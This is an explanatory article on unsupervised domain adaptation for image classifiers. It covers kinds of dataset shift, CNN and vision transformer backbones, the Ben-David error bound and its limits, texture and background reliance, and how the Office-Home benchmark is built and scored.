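# Vision transformers under domain shift, and what Office-Home and similar adaptation benchmarks measure

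## What is domain shift, and what is unsupervised domain adaptation?

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In image classification, where a model assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, the images may differ in camera, lighting, place or style of depiction, and accuracy usually falls as a result. Unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) is a group of training methods that aim to recover the lost accuracy using unlabeled images of the new kind.

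Training a classifier on product photographs and running it on clip art gives a simple example of domain shift. Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, released Office-Home, a dataset of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday object. Its product pictures come from amazon.com and show the object without a background, and its clip art comes from several clip-art websites. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, trained a classifier on the product pictures and then ran it on other pictures of the same 65 kinds of object. Its accuracy was 77.4% on ordinary camera photographs, 59.5% on paintings, sketches and other art, and 41.7% on clip art. Random guessing would give about 1.5%, so a good deal of what the classifier learned carries over to clip art, although it still gets most of those pictures wrong.

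Some terms, fixed here for everything that follows. A domain is a body of images with its own distribution, such as product photographs or clip art. The source is the domain whose labels the model trains on, and the target is the domain on which the model must work. Accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly. (Musgrave and colleagues compute that share for each class and then average over the classes, so that a class with many images counts no more than a class with few.)

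### Three kinds of shift

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its label. A domain then corresponds to a joint distribution $P(x, y)$, the probability of drawing that image together with that label. It factors in two ways:

$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y).$$

Here $P(x)$ is the distribution of images, $P(y)$ is how common each class is, $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of each label for a given image, and $P(x \mid y)$ is the distribution of images within a given class. In *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), each kind of shift is a change in one of these factors while the factor it multiplies to give $P(x, y)$ stays the same.

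- Covariate shift changes $P(x)$ and keeps $P(y \mid x)$: photographs of kettles give way to drawings of kettles, and a kettle is still a kettle.
- Label shift changes $P(y)$ and keeps $P(x \mid y)$: the same camera photographs the same sorts of object in a second shop, which stocks far more chairs and hardly any fans.
- Concept shift changes $P(y \mid x)$ itself: the source's annotators label a picture of a flat screen "monitor", and the target's annotators label the identical picture "television".

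By Bayes' rule, label shift also changes $P(y \mid x)$ for ambiguous images. Suppose a mug and a bucket are equally likely to produce a particular blurred picture. If the source has as many mugs as buckets, the correct probability for "mug" is 0.5. If mugs are nine times as common as buckets in the target, it is 0.9. The definition of "mug" is the same in both domains, so this is not concept shift, which here means a change in what counts as a member of each class.

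Concept shift is also the hardest of the three, because no learning procedure can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels (*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, 2023). It is even harder to handle without target labels. If only the labeling convention has changed, the target images are the same as they would have been without the shift, so the shift can't be detected from them.

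*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) points out that, without target labels, the data alone cannot show whether a shift is covariate shift or label shift, so anyone choosing a remedy has to assume which one applies. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, reports the criticism that neither type is sufficient for common domain adaptation tasks, and studies a broader type that includes both.

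Covariate shift is the natural first description of the difference between product photographs and clip art. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, judge that in Office-Home and most similar datasets the domain changes the images but probably carries no information about the true mapping from image to label. A classifier, however, only learns an approximation of that mapping, fitted to the source images.

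### The adaptation setting

UDA uses a source set of labeled images, $\mathcal{D}_s = \{(x_i^s, y_i^s)\}_{i=1}^{N_s}$, and a target set of unlabeled images, $\mathcal{D}_t = \{x_i^t\}_{i=1}^{N_t}$. In the standard version, both domains have the same classes (partial and universal adaptation relax this). To adapt from product photographs to clip art in Office-Home, for example, a method may train on all of the roughly 4,400 labeled product photographs and about as many unlabeled clip art images. The resulting model is scored by its accuracy on the target.

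Unsupervised domain adaptation uses no target labels for training and, strictly, none for tuning either. Musgrave and colleagues argue that someone who had labeled a few target images to tune the model would do better to train on them, but that would be semi-supervised adaptation, which is a different problem. Benchmarks include target labels for scoring, so researchers must refrain from using them until the final evaluation.

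Papers also usually report accuracy on the same target images that the method trained on without labels, whereas a deployed model would receive new ones. Musgrave and colleagues tested whether this matters by holding out a fifth of each domain. It made little difference on Office-Home, where accuracy on the held-out images was within half a percentage point of accuracy on the training images, averaged over the methods that beat the unadapted model.

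Three neighboring settings differ from UDA in what data is available, and when.

- Domain generalization allows no target images at all during training, so the model must rely on whatever its source domains have in common.
- Source-free adaptation starts from a model already trained on the source and adapts it to the unlabeled target set, usually in several passes, without access to the source images.
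- Test-time adaptation also starts from a finished source model but updates it while it is in use; in the online form described in *Progressive Conditioned Scale-Shift Recalibration of Self-Attention for Online Test-time Adaptation* (2025), each test image comes by only once.

Source-free adaptation and test-time adaptation are easy to confuse because both do without source images. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) separates them by when the model learns from target images. In source-free adaptation the model learns from them in a training phase before testing, while in test-time adaptation it learns during testing.

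### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the source-only model

Researchers rarely train a network from scratch on a few thousand product pictures. *A Broad Study of Pre-training for Domain Generalization and Adaptation* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes domain adaptation work as having two steps. The first, pretraining, fits a network to a very large general dataset. The second, transfer, continues the training on the task at hand, which is called fine-tuning.

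The usual pretraining dataset is ImageNet-1K, with about 1.28 million labeled images in 1,000 classes. Its superset, ImageNet-21k (also called ImageNet-22K), has about 14 million images. JFT-300M, an in-house Google dataset, has 303 million. Some newer networks learn from web images paired with text instead.

A classifier can be written as two functions, $f(x) = w(\phi(x))$. The backbone $\phi$ turns an image into a vector of numbers, called its features, and the classifier head $w$ turns the features into a score for each class. Fine-tuning replaces the pretrained head with a new one, because the old head's 1,000 outputs don't match the new classes. With 768 features and 65 classes, a single-layer head has about 50,000 weights, while the backbone has tens of millions. Both parts are usually trained on the new data, often with a higher learning rate for the head. Kim and colleagues used a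 rate for the head ten times that of the pretrained layers.

A source-only model is a pretrained network fine-tuned only on the labeled source images. The 41.7% on clip art above is a source-only score. Source-only accuracy is the basic baseline for UDA, because an adaptation method that cannot beat it has gained nothing from the target images. The name is a bit misleading, since the model has also learned from the million or more labeled images used in pretraining. Kim and colleagues note that many Office-Home classes, such as chair and clock, are also in ImageNet.

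### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

For years the standard backbone was a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters, typically 3-by-3 grids of learned weights, across the image. Each filter computes the same weighted sum at every position, so when an object shifts sideways, the responses shift with it. Each output of a layer depends only on a small neighborhood of that layer's input, so the network combines information from distant parts of the image only after many layers.

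ResNet-50 is the CNN that most adaptation papers use. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) made such deep networks trainable with shortcut connections, which add a block's input $x$ to the output of its layers, $\mathcal{F}(x)$. The block computes $\mathcal{F}(x) + x$, so its layers only have to learn a correction to $x$. As an image passes through the 50 layers, the grid of positions shrinks from 112 by 112 to 7 by 7. The network then averages the features at these 49 positions into one feature vector.

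A vision transformer (ViT) does not use sliding filters. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to pieces of an image in place of words. The 2020 paper's ViT-B/16 model (B for the "Base" size, 16 for the width of a piece in pixels) processes an image of 224 by 224 pixels as follows.

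1. It cuts the image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches, 196 in all. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels with three color values per pixel, which makes 768 numbers.
2. A learned linear map turns each patch into an embedding, a vector that here also has 768 entries.
3. It puts one extra learned vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence, which now has 197 tokens.
4. It adds a learned position embedding to every token. Without this the network would have no information about where in the image a patch came from.
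5. The sequence passes through 12 identical-looking blocks, each with its own weights. A block applies self-attention, which mixes information between tokens, and then a small two-layer network (an MLP) to each token separately.
6. The head reads the final state of the class token and predicts the label from that alone.

Self-attention is the step that matters most for the comparison with CNNs. Stack the tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$. Three learned matrices produce queries $Q = XW_Q$, keys $K = XW_K$ and values $V = XW_V$, and then

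$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V.$$

Row $i$ of $QK^\top$ holds the dot products of token $i$'s query with the keys of all 197 tokens, including its own. The softmax turns that row into positive weights that sum to one, and the new token $i$ is the weighted average of all the values. So even in the first layer, a patch showing a handle can draw on a patch showing a spout on the far side of the picture, if the learned weights favor it.

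Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query, keeps the dot products from growing with $d$. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d$, and large dot products make the gradients of the softmax nearly vanish. Each block of ViT-B runs 12 of these attention operations, called heads, in parallel, each with $d = 64$, and combines their outputs with another linear map. As in ResNet-50, shortcuts add the input of each step to its output. A block computes $z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z$ and then $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$, where LN normalizes each token and MSA is the multi-head attention.

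A CNN has locality and the two-dimensional layout of the image built into every layer, while a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. This puts ViTs at a disadvantage on smaller datasets. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs trained on ImageNet-1K without strong regularization were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of comparable size. ViTs pretrained on 14 million to 300 million images matched or beat the best CNNs.

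*Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (Touvron et al., 2020) introduced DeiT, which keeps the ViT architecture but changes the training so that ImageNet-1K is enough data to train it. Some DeiT models also have an extra token trained to reproduce a CNN's predictions, so the CNN influences what those models learn.

*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) changed the architecture instead. Swin starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels and computes attention only inside windows of 7 by 7 patches. It shifts the windows from one layer to the next so that information can cross their borders, and it merges neighboring patches as depth increases, so the grid shrinks as it does in a CNN. It averages over positions at the end, as ResNet-50 does, instead of using a class token.

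| Backbone | Type | Parameters | Usual pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 23 million | ImageNet-1K |
| DeiT-S | ViT | 21 million | ImageNet-1K |
| Swin-T | windowed transformer | 27 million | ImageNet-1K |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT | 86 million | ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M |
| DeiT-B | ViT | 86 million | ImageNet-1K |
| Swin-B | windowed transformer | 88 million | ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-22K |

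The sizes of the three smaller models come from Kim and colleagues, who compared them because they are close in size and share their pretraining data. Comparing ResNet-50 with ViT-B/16 is much less controlled, because the transformer has nearly four times the parameters and has often been pretrained on at least ten times as many images. Accuracy also varies with training when the architecture stays the same. Liu and colleagues list three results on ImageNet's validation images for the 86-million-parameter ViT-B design, all at a resolution of 384 by 384 pixels. The original ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1K reaches 77.9%, DeiT-B with the same data and a better training recipe reaches 83.1%, and ViT-B/16 with ImageNet-22K pretraining reaches 84.0%.

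## Why does a model trained on one kind of image fail on another?

The standard theoretical answer comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010), which bounds a classifier's error on the target domain by the sum of its error on the source domain, a distance between the two domains, and the error of the best single classifier for both. The bound shows when failure is possible but not which image features cause it, so researchers have had to investigate the causes by experimenting on trained networks.

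### The Ben-David bound

The theory deals with two-class problems. Write $\mathcal{H}$ for the hypothesis class, the set of all classifiers that training could produce. For a ResNet-50, that means every possible setting of its weights. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ be the probabilities that classifier $h$ mislabels a random source image and a random target image, and let $P_S$ and $P_T$ be the two distributions of images. Then for every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$,

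$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P_S, P_T) + \lambda.$$

The source error $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is easy to estimate, because the source has labels.

The $\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}$-divergence measures how differently pairs of classifiers can disagree on the two domains:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(P_S, P_T) = 2 \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \bigl|\Pr_S[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_T[h(x) \ne h'(x)]\bigr|.$$

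If two classifiers disagree on 2% of product photographs and 60% of clip art, half the divergence is at least 0.58. It may be higher, since the definition uses the pair of classifiers in the class whose disagreement rates differ most between the two domains. Disagreement between classifiers doesn't depend on the true labels, so unlabeled images are in principle enough to estimate the divergence.

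The joint error $\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} [\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)]$ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve on the source and target domains. Estimating it requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues assumed it was negligible in their experiments on product reviews. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ does well on both domains, and making the image distributions look alike cannot help. The monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls the bound "not a magic transfer theorem".

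The proof is short. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that attains $\lambda$.

1. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. So $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is at most $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$ plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most $\frac{1}{2} d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$.
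3. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$.

The sum of these terms is an upper bound on the target error. For example, if the source error is 0.05, half the divergence is 0.20 and the joint error is 0.04, the target error can't exceed 0.29. The argument doesn't require covariate shift, so the two domains may follow different labeling rules, as long as some classifier does well on both.

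### Measuring the distance with a domain classifier

Searching all pairs of neural networks for the worst disagreement is not feasible. In an earlier paper, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, used a stand-in that has become known as the proxy A-distance. They trained a classifier to tell source examples from target examples and converted its error $\varepsilon$ (no subscript, since this is a different task) into a distance:

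$$\hat{d}_A = 2(1 - 2\varepsilon).$$

With equally many examples from each domain, the classifier's error $\varepsilon$ is the average of two rates: the share of source examples it labels "target" and the share of target examples it labels "source". So $1 - 2\varepsilon$ is the share of target examples it labels "target" minus the share of source examples it labels "target". The distance is twice this difference. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the difference is 0.9 and the distance is 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the classifier does no better than chance and the distance is 0.

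The experiment in that paper took a part-of-speech tagger, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, trained it on the *Wall Street Journal*, and applied it to biomedical abstracts. It compared the original features, random projections of them, and features from structural correspondence learning, which describes each word feature by how often it occurs with features common to both domains.

| Features | Source training loss | Proxy A-distance | Target error |
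|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence | 0.07 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

The two lower rows have almost the same distance, but one has more than twice the target error of the other. Random projection made the domains hard to tell apart by discarding information the tagger needed, and it did much worse than the original features, whose distance is near the maximum. A small distance therefore helps only if the source error is also small. Many later methods are designed to reduce both, including adversarial alignment, which trains the backbone to produce features that a domain classifier cannot separate.

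### Why aligned features are not enough

A model can have a small error on the source domain and a large error on the target domain, even when the distance between the two domains is small. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an example in which each input is a single number instead of an image.

Source points are uniform between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −1/2 and label 0 otherwise. Target points are uniform between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 3/2 and label 0 otherwise. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 and 0 elsewhere makes no mistakes on either domain, so $\lambda = 0$. A feature map that adds 1 to every source point and subtracts 1 from every target point makes both domains uniform between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can do better than guessing.

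The labels now clash, however. The source point −0.25 has label 1 and moves to 0.75. The target point 1.75 has label 0 and also moves to 0.75. The same thing happens at every other feature value, so whatever a classifier answers there, it is right on one domain and wrong on the other:

$$\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) = 1 \quad \text{for every } h.$$

A classifier with no source errors gets every target point wrong. The bound still holds because the feature map has raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. The alignment created a conflict over labels that was absent from the original points, and neither the source error nor the distance reflects it.

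Mapping each target point $x$ to $2 - x$ instead would also match the domains perfectly, and the labels would agree too. Unlabeled target data cannot distinguish this good map from the bad one. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) analyzes a similar case, where two features both give zero source error and perfect alignment but only one classifies the target, and concludes that no method could choose between them from the available data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) compares adaptation to causal inference and notes that success often depends entirely on assumptions about things nobody can observe.

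That example is artificial, but label shift routinely produces a milder version of the problem. Suppose mugs and buckets are equally common in the source, but mugs make up 90% of the target. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, a classifier that uses them must label the same share $p$ of images "mug" in both. Its error is then at least $|p - 0.5|$ on the source and at least $|p - 0.9|$ on the target, so the two errors add up to at least 0.4. A classifier that is perfect on the source has $p = 0.5$ and so mislabels at least 40% of the target. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) uses the same link between matched features and matched predictions to build a case where alignment does worse than random guessing, although plain training on the source would have generalized.

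Zhao and colleagues proved a version that also covers imperfect alignment. Let $d_{JS}$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions, which runs from 0 for identical ones to 1 for ones with no overlap. Write $Y$ for the true labels and $Z$ for the features. If the labels differ between the domains by at least as much as the features do, then

$$\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\bigr)^2.$$

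For the mugs and buckets with perfect alignment, this guarantees a combined error of at least about 0.07, well below the 0.4 from direct counting. The inequality is not the tightest possible, but it still shows that when class proportions differ, driving the feature distance to zero sets a minimum on the combined error.

When a domain-adversarial network was trained on four pairs of digit datasets with differing class proportions, its target accuracy rose within ten iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept improving. That fits the theorem, but the datasets also differ in style, so the difference in class proportions may not be the only cause.

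### Texture, shape and background

A network learns whatever features predict the label in its training images, and some of those features are missing or misleading in the target images. Texture is the best-known candidate for such a feature. A photographed kettle has a metallic sheen, while a clip art kettle may have only an outline and a flat color.

The evidence that CNNs rely on texture began with a 2019 experiment in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear's outline with a clock's surface. CNNs trained on ImageNet more often named the texture, whereas people more often named the shape. The test has since drawn much criticism. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of its 1,280 images are hard for anyone to recognize. When ImageNet-trained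 CNNs could choose among all their classes, they named the intended shape only 4% of the time and the intended texture 21% of the time. The usual score also depends only on the ratio of shape answers to texture answers, so a model that correctly names 8% of shapes and 2% of textures scores the same as one that names 80% and 20%.

Researchers can also test whether a network relies on a cue by removing that cue. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, altered 800 ImageNet pictures from 16 categories in several ways and measured how much of its accuracy a network kept each time. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% when a filter smoothed away texture but left edges mostly intact. It kept only 28% when the researchers cut each picture into a 6-by-6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape, while people kept 76%. With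 a modern training recipe, the same ResNet-50 architecture kept 62% after shuffling, so much of the weakness came from how the network was trained.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in a reply, *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They objected that shuffling might destroy more information about the category than smoothing does, so they measured how much each kind of damage reduced the separation between categories in a fixed space of hand-designed features. When the reductions were equal, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from blurring the image than from warping it, which suggests that the networks depend more on texture than on shape.

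But the reply also replaced shuffling with smooth warping, and the edge-preserving filter with Gaussian blur. Burgert and colleagues' measurements show that Gaussian blur removes more shape information than the filter does, so some of the loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to texture may come from removing shape. Whether CNNs depend more on texture or on local shape remains unsettled. The answer matters less for domain shift, since drawings change both texture and local shape. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended much more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs.

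A simpler cause of failure is reliance on the background. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that ImageNet classifiers do fairly well when only the background is visible, and that backgrounds chosen to mislead can make standard models misclassify up to 87.5% of images. More accurate models tended to depend on backgrounds less. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training pictures show waterbirds over water and landbirds over land. *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (2026) tested an encoder on this dataset whose training objective pushes the features of different classes into separate subspaces. It correctly classified 10.90% of waterbirds shown over land, below the 50% expected from guessing.

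These background failures are due to spurious correlation, because the background was correlated with the label in the training images but not in the test images. Backgrounds can't fully explain the errors on Office-Home, where a network fine-tuned on product pictures without backgrounds still gets most clip art wrong.

### Feature contamination

*Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proved that a network can fail on a new domain because of features uncorrelated with the label.

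Their theorem concerns artificial data. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, with equal probability, and is a weighted sum of orthogonal feature vectors $m_j$:

$$x = \sum_{j \in \text{core}} y\, z_j m_j + \sum_{j \in \text{background}} z_j m_j.$$

The weights $z_j$ are independent of each other and of the label, and in training they all lie between 0 and 1. Core features change sign with the label, so they predict it perfectly. Background features include anything unrelated to the label, such as drawing style or the scenery behind an object. In the test data, the core features keep the same distribution, but the background weights lie between −1 and 0. A classifier that used only the core features would classify both the training and test data correctly.

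The network has two layers and uses the ReLU function, $\max(0, u)$, so a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative. The output weights stay fixed, and stochastic gradient descent with weight decay trains the rest from a random start. Under these assumptions, with high probability, the training loss falls to nearly zero while the loss on the shifted data stays large.

The cause is an asymmetry between the classes. Early in training, many neurons become active for nearly all examples of one class and for almost none of the other. A neuron's weights change only in response to examples on which it is active. For a neuron that responds to class +1, the update along background feature $m_j$ is proportional to

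$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbf{1}_{y=+1} - \mathbf{1}_{y=-1})\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{active}}\; z_j\bigr].$$

If the neuron were equally active for both classes, the two parts would cancel, because $z_j$ has the same average in each. But it is inactive for class −1, so only the positive part remains, and the neuron accumulates background features along with the core ones. When the background weights turn negative in the test data, they lower the neuron's input and can switch it off, which also removes its response to the core features. A linear network, which has no inactive neurons, provably accumulates almost none of the background features.

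In their main experiment on real images, Zhang and colleagues tried to copy pretrained models such as CLIP, a family of models trained on web images paired with text that hold up unusually well under domain shift. They trained new networks of the same architecture to reproduce the pretrained models' features on ordinary training images, then fitted a linear classifier on top. The experiment covered six pretrained models and eight datasets. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar images, but on the ImageNet-based tests they closed only about half of the robustness gap between standard models and the originals. They did worse still on DomainNet, a dataset that includes drawings and paintings. Zhang and colleagues argue that spurious correlations in the original features cannot explain the difference, because they would have hurt the copies and the originals alike.

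That argument rules out one explanation but doesn't establish contamination, because a copy that matches its teacher on one set of images can differ from it elsewhere for many reasons. More direct evidence comes from a test in which the researchers padded CIFAR-10's small photographs with red pixels unrelated to the labels. Visualizations of a ResNet trained on these images showed clear color differences in its learned features, so the irrelevant red had affected what the model learned. The researchers also found that ResNets and ViTs develop the class asymmetry that the theorem relies on.

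The theorem covers two-layer networks trained from scratch on two classes, whereas adaptation work starts from pretrained networks. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that diverse pretraining keeps the irrelevant features but represents them more linearly, which would reduce the damage. They have preliminary evidence but no proof.

### What the bound leaves open

Recent theory has mostly extended the 2010 bound. *Concept-Based Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2025) keeps the source error, the divergence and the joint error, and adds a term for mistakes in predicting human-readable concepts. *Joint Distribution Alignment for Universal Domain Adaptation* (2026) compares the joint distributions of images and labels instead of the images alone, which would expose the clash of labels in Zhao and colleagues' example. But the target has no labels, so its algorithm treats the model's own predictions,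 called pseudo-labels, as true labels, and these don't supply the missing information.

As a number, the bound is rarely informative for neural networks. Estimating the divergence from $m$ unlabeled images per domain adds a sampling term of

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d \log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the hypothesis class is. For deep networks, $d$ grows faster than the number of weights. Even putting in just the 23 million weights of ResNet-50, with 4,400 images per domain, gives a term above 1,000, in a limit on an error rate that can never exceed 1. More unlabeled images shrink this term but leave the true divergence and $\lambda$ where they are.

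Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 published bounds and found that none of the original papers had computed its whole bound. They computed four, two of which they had to adapt, on a digit task and an X-ray task chosen to be favorable. All four were above 1, the highest possible error rate, and therefore vacuous. Some became tight with a technique that first trains the network briefly on part of the data, so that the bound's penalty term depends only on how far the weights move afterwards. The tightest bound they could estimate also requires that any image in the target could have occurred in the source, which is hardly true of clip art and product photographs.

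The bound can also be loose because the divergence uses the worst-case pair of classifiers, which may include ones that no sensible training run would produce. In *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2020) obtain smaller divergences by restricting the comparison to part of the hypothesis class, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider this approach intractable too, because the right subset is hard to find. The proxy A-distance is easy to compute, but it is a lower bound on the divergence, so substituting it into the inequality no longer gives a valid upper bound on target error.

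The theory still gets some broad patterns right. When Ben-David and colleagues trained models on reviews of various products and tested them on reviews of clothing, error on the clothing reviews was higher for training sources at a greater proxy distance, even though the distance alone was sometimes too large to give a meaningful limit on that error.

The upper limits on target error don't show which of two adaptation methods is better. Suppose methods A and B both have a source error of 0.05, and half the divergence is 0.10 for A and 0.30 for B. These terms can be measured without target labels, and they favor A. But if A's alignment has raised $\lambda$ to 0.40 while B's $\lambda$ is 0.05, the limits are 0.55 for A and 0.40 for B. A could still have the lower true error, say 0.20 against 0.35 for B, because each true error can lie anywhere below its limit.

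## How is Office-Home built, and how is its score computed?

The theoretical bounds can't rank adaptation methods, so researchers rank them by accuracy on datasets that include target labels for scoring. Office-Home is one of the most widely used. It has four domains, and pairing each one as the source with each of the others as the target gives twelve tasks. The headline score is the mean of the twelve accuracies.

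### The images

Venkateswara and colleagues built Office-Home because they considered the existing adaptation datasets too small for deep learning. The most popular one, Office-31, had 4,110 images in 31 classes. According to Voxel51's *Dataset Card for Office-Home*, a web crawler searched for around 120 kinds of object and collected over 100,000 images. The team then removed images that did not show the object, and classes with too few images. They also filtered by hand for quality and size. This left 65 classes and 15,588 images.

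| Domain | Content | Collected from | Images | Images in smallest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | sketches, paintings, ornaments | sites such as DeviantArt and Flickr | 2,427 | 15 |
| Clipart | clip art | several clip-art websites | 4,365 | 39 |
| Product | objects without a background | amazon.com | 4,439 | 38 |
| Real-World | ordinary camera photographs | sites such as DeviantArt and Flickr | 4,357 | 23 |

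The domain totals come from *Open Set Domain Adaptation with Vision-language models via Gradient-aware Separation* (2025). Those in *A Survey on Visual Transfer Learning using Knowledge Graphs* (2022) differ by at most 14 images in any domain.

No class has more than 99 images in any domain. The original paper gives an average of around 70 images per class. That is roughly right for the three larger domains, which average about 67 each, but Art averages only about 37. The main difficulty in building the dataset was finding enough public-domain images in all four styles, and this seems to have affected Art most.

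The classes are everyday objects such as beds, kettles, forks and sneakers. Some are easy to confuse even in a good photograph. For example, pen, pencil and marker are separate classes, as are computer, laptop and monitor. Image quality also varies widely. The smallest clip art is 18 by 18 pixels, and the largest photograph is 6,500 by 4,900.

### Twelve pairs and one average

The standard protocol goes as follows.

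1. Pick a source and a target, such as Art and Clipart. Four domains give 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs, because Art to Clipart and Clipart to Art are different transfer tasks.
2. Start from a pretrained network and train it on all the labeled source images and all the target images, without the target labels.
3. Use the trained network to label those same target images, and compute the share it gets right.
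4. Do this for all twelve pairs and take the plain mean.

If $A_{s \to t}$ is the accuracy on target $t$ after training with source $s$, the cross-domain average is

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{12} \sum_{s \neq t} A_{s \to t}.$$

Each domain is the target in three of the twelve pairs, so each contributes a quarter of the score regardless of its size. Art has 16% of the images, so one Art image counts 1.8 times as much as one Clipart image.

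*Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* also reported the first results on Office-Home. All the methods used VGG-F, an eight-layer CNN pretrained on ImageNet. Four older methods that adapt fixed features averaged between 30.34% and 37.91%. DANN, a domain-adversarial network, averaged 44.94%. The paper's own method, domain adaptive hashing (DAH), averaged 45.54%. DAH turns each image into a 64-bit code and trains the network to give similar codes to source images of the same class. It also pushes each target image's code towards those of a single source class.

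DAH's average lead of 0.60 points over DANN is small. DANN scores higher on five of the twelve pairs in the paper's table, although the paper describes DAH as consistently better than the alternatives on Office-Home. Lengthening the code from 64 to 128 bits raised DAH's average to 46.26%, a larger gain than its lead over DANN. The table also has no source-only row, so it doesn't show how much either method gained from the unlabeled target images.

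### How hard is each target without any shift?

A low score on a target domain can mean that what the model learned from the source transferred poorly, or that the target's images are hard to classify. The Office-Home paper includes a rough check on this. Venkateswara and colleagues trained a linear classifier on VGG-F features within each domain, using five-fold cross-validation. They trained on four fifths of the domain's labeled images, tested on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every fifth had been tested. Because the training and test images come from the same domain, this test involves no domain shift. The table below compares the results with DAH's accuracy on the same domain, averaged over the three possible sources.

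| Target | Trained on labels from the same domain | DAH, mean over three sources | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 44.99 | 36.53 | 8.46 |
| Clipart | 53.95 | 38.80 | 15.15 |
| Product | 66.41 | 51.74 | 14.67 |
| Real-World | 59.70 | 55.08 | 4.62 |

DAH scored lowest on Art, but Art is also hard for a classifier trained on labeled Art images, which gets more than half of the other Art images wrong. A classifier trained on labeled Product images gets two thirds of the other Product images right. Compared with these same-domain classifiers, DAH fell short by much more on Clipart and Product than on Art. When adapting from Real-World to Art, it scored 44.99%, exactly matching the classifier trained on Art, without using any Art labels.

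In the Ben-David bound, a target that is hard for every classifier adds to the joint error $\lambda$, whatever the source.

The differences in the table only roughly measure how much domain shift lowers accuracy. The same-domain classifier is linear and uses fixed features, whereas DAH fine-tunes the network, so the figures in the first column are lower than they could be. Art also has only about 30 training images per class, compared with about 54 in each of the other domains, so it may seem harder partly because it has fewer examples.

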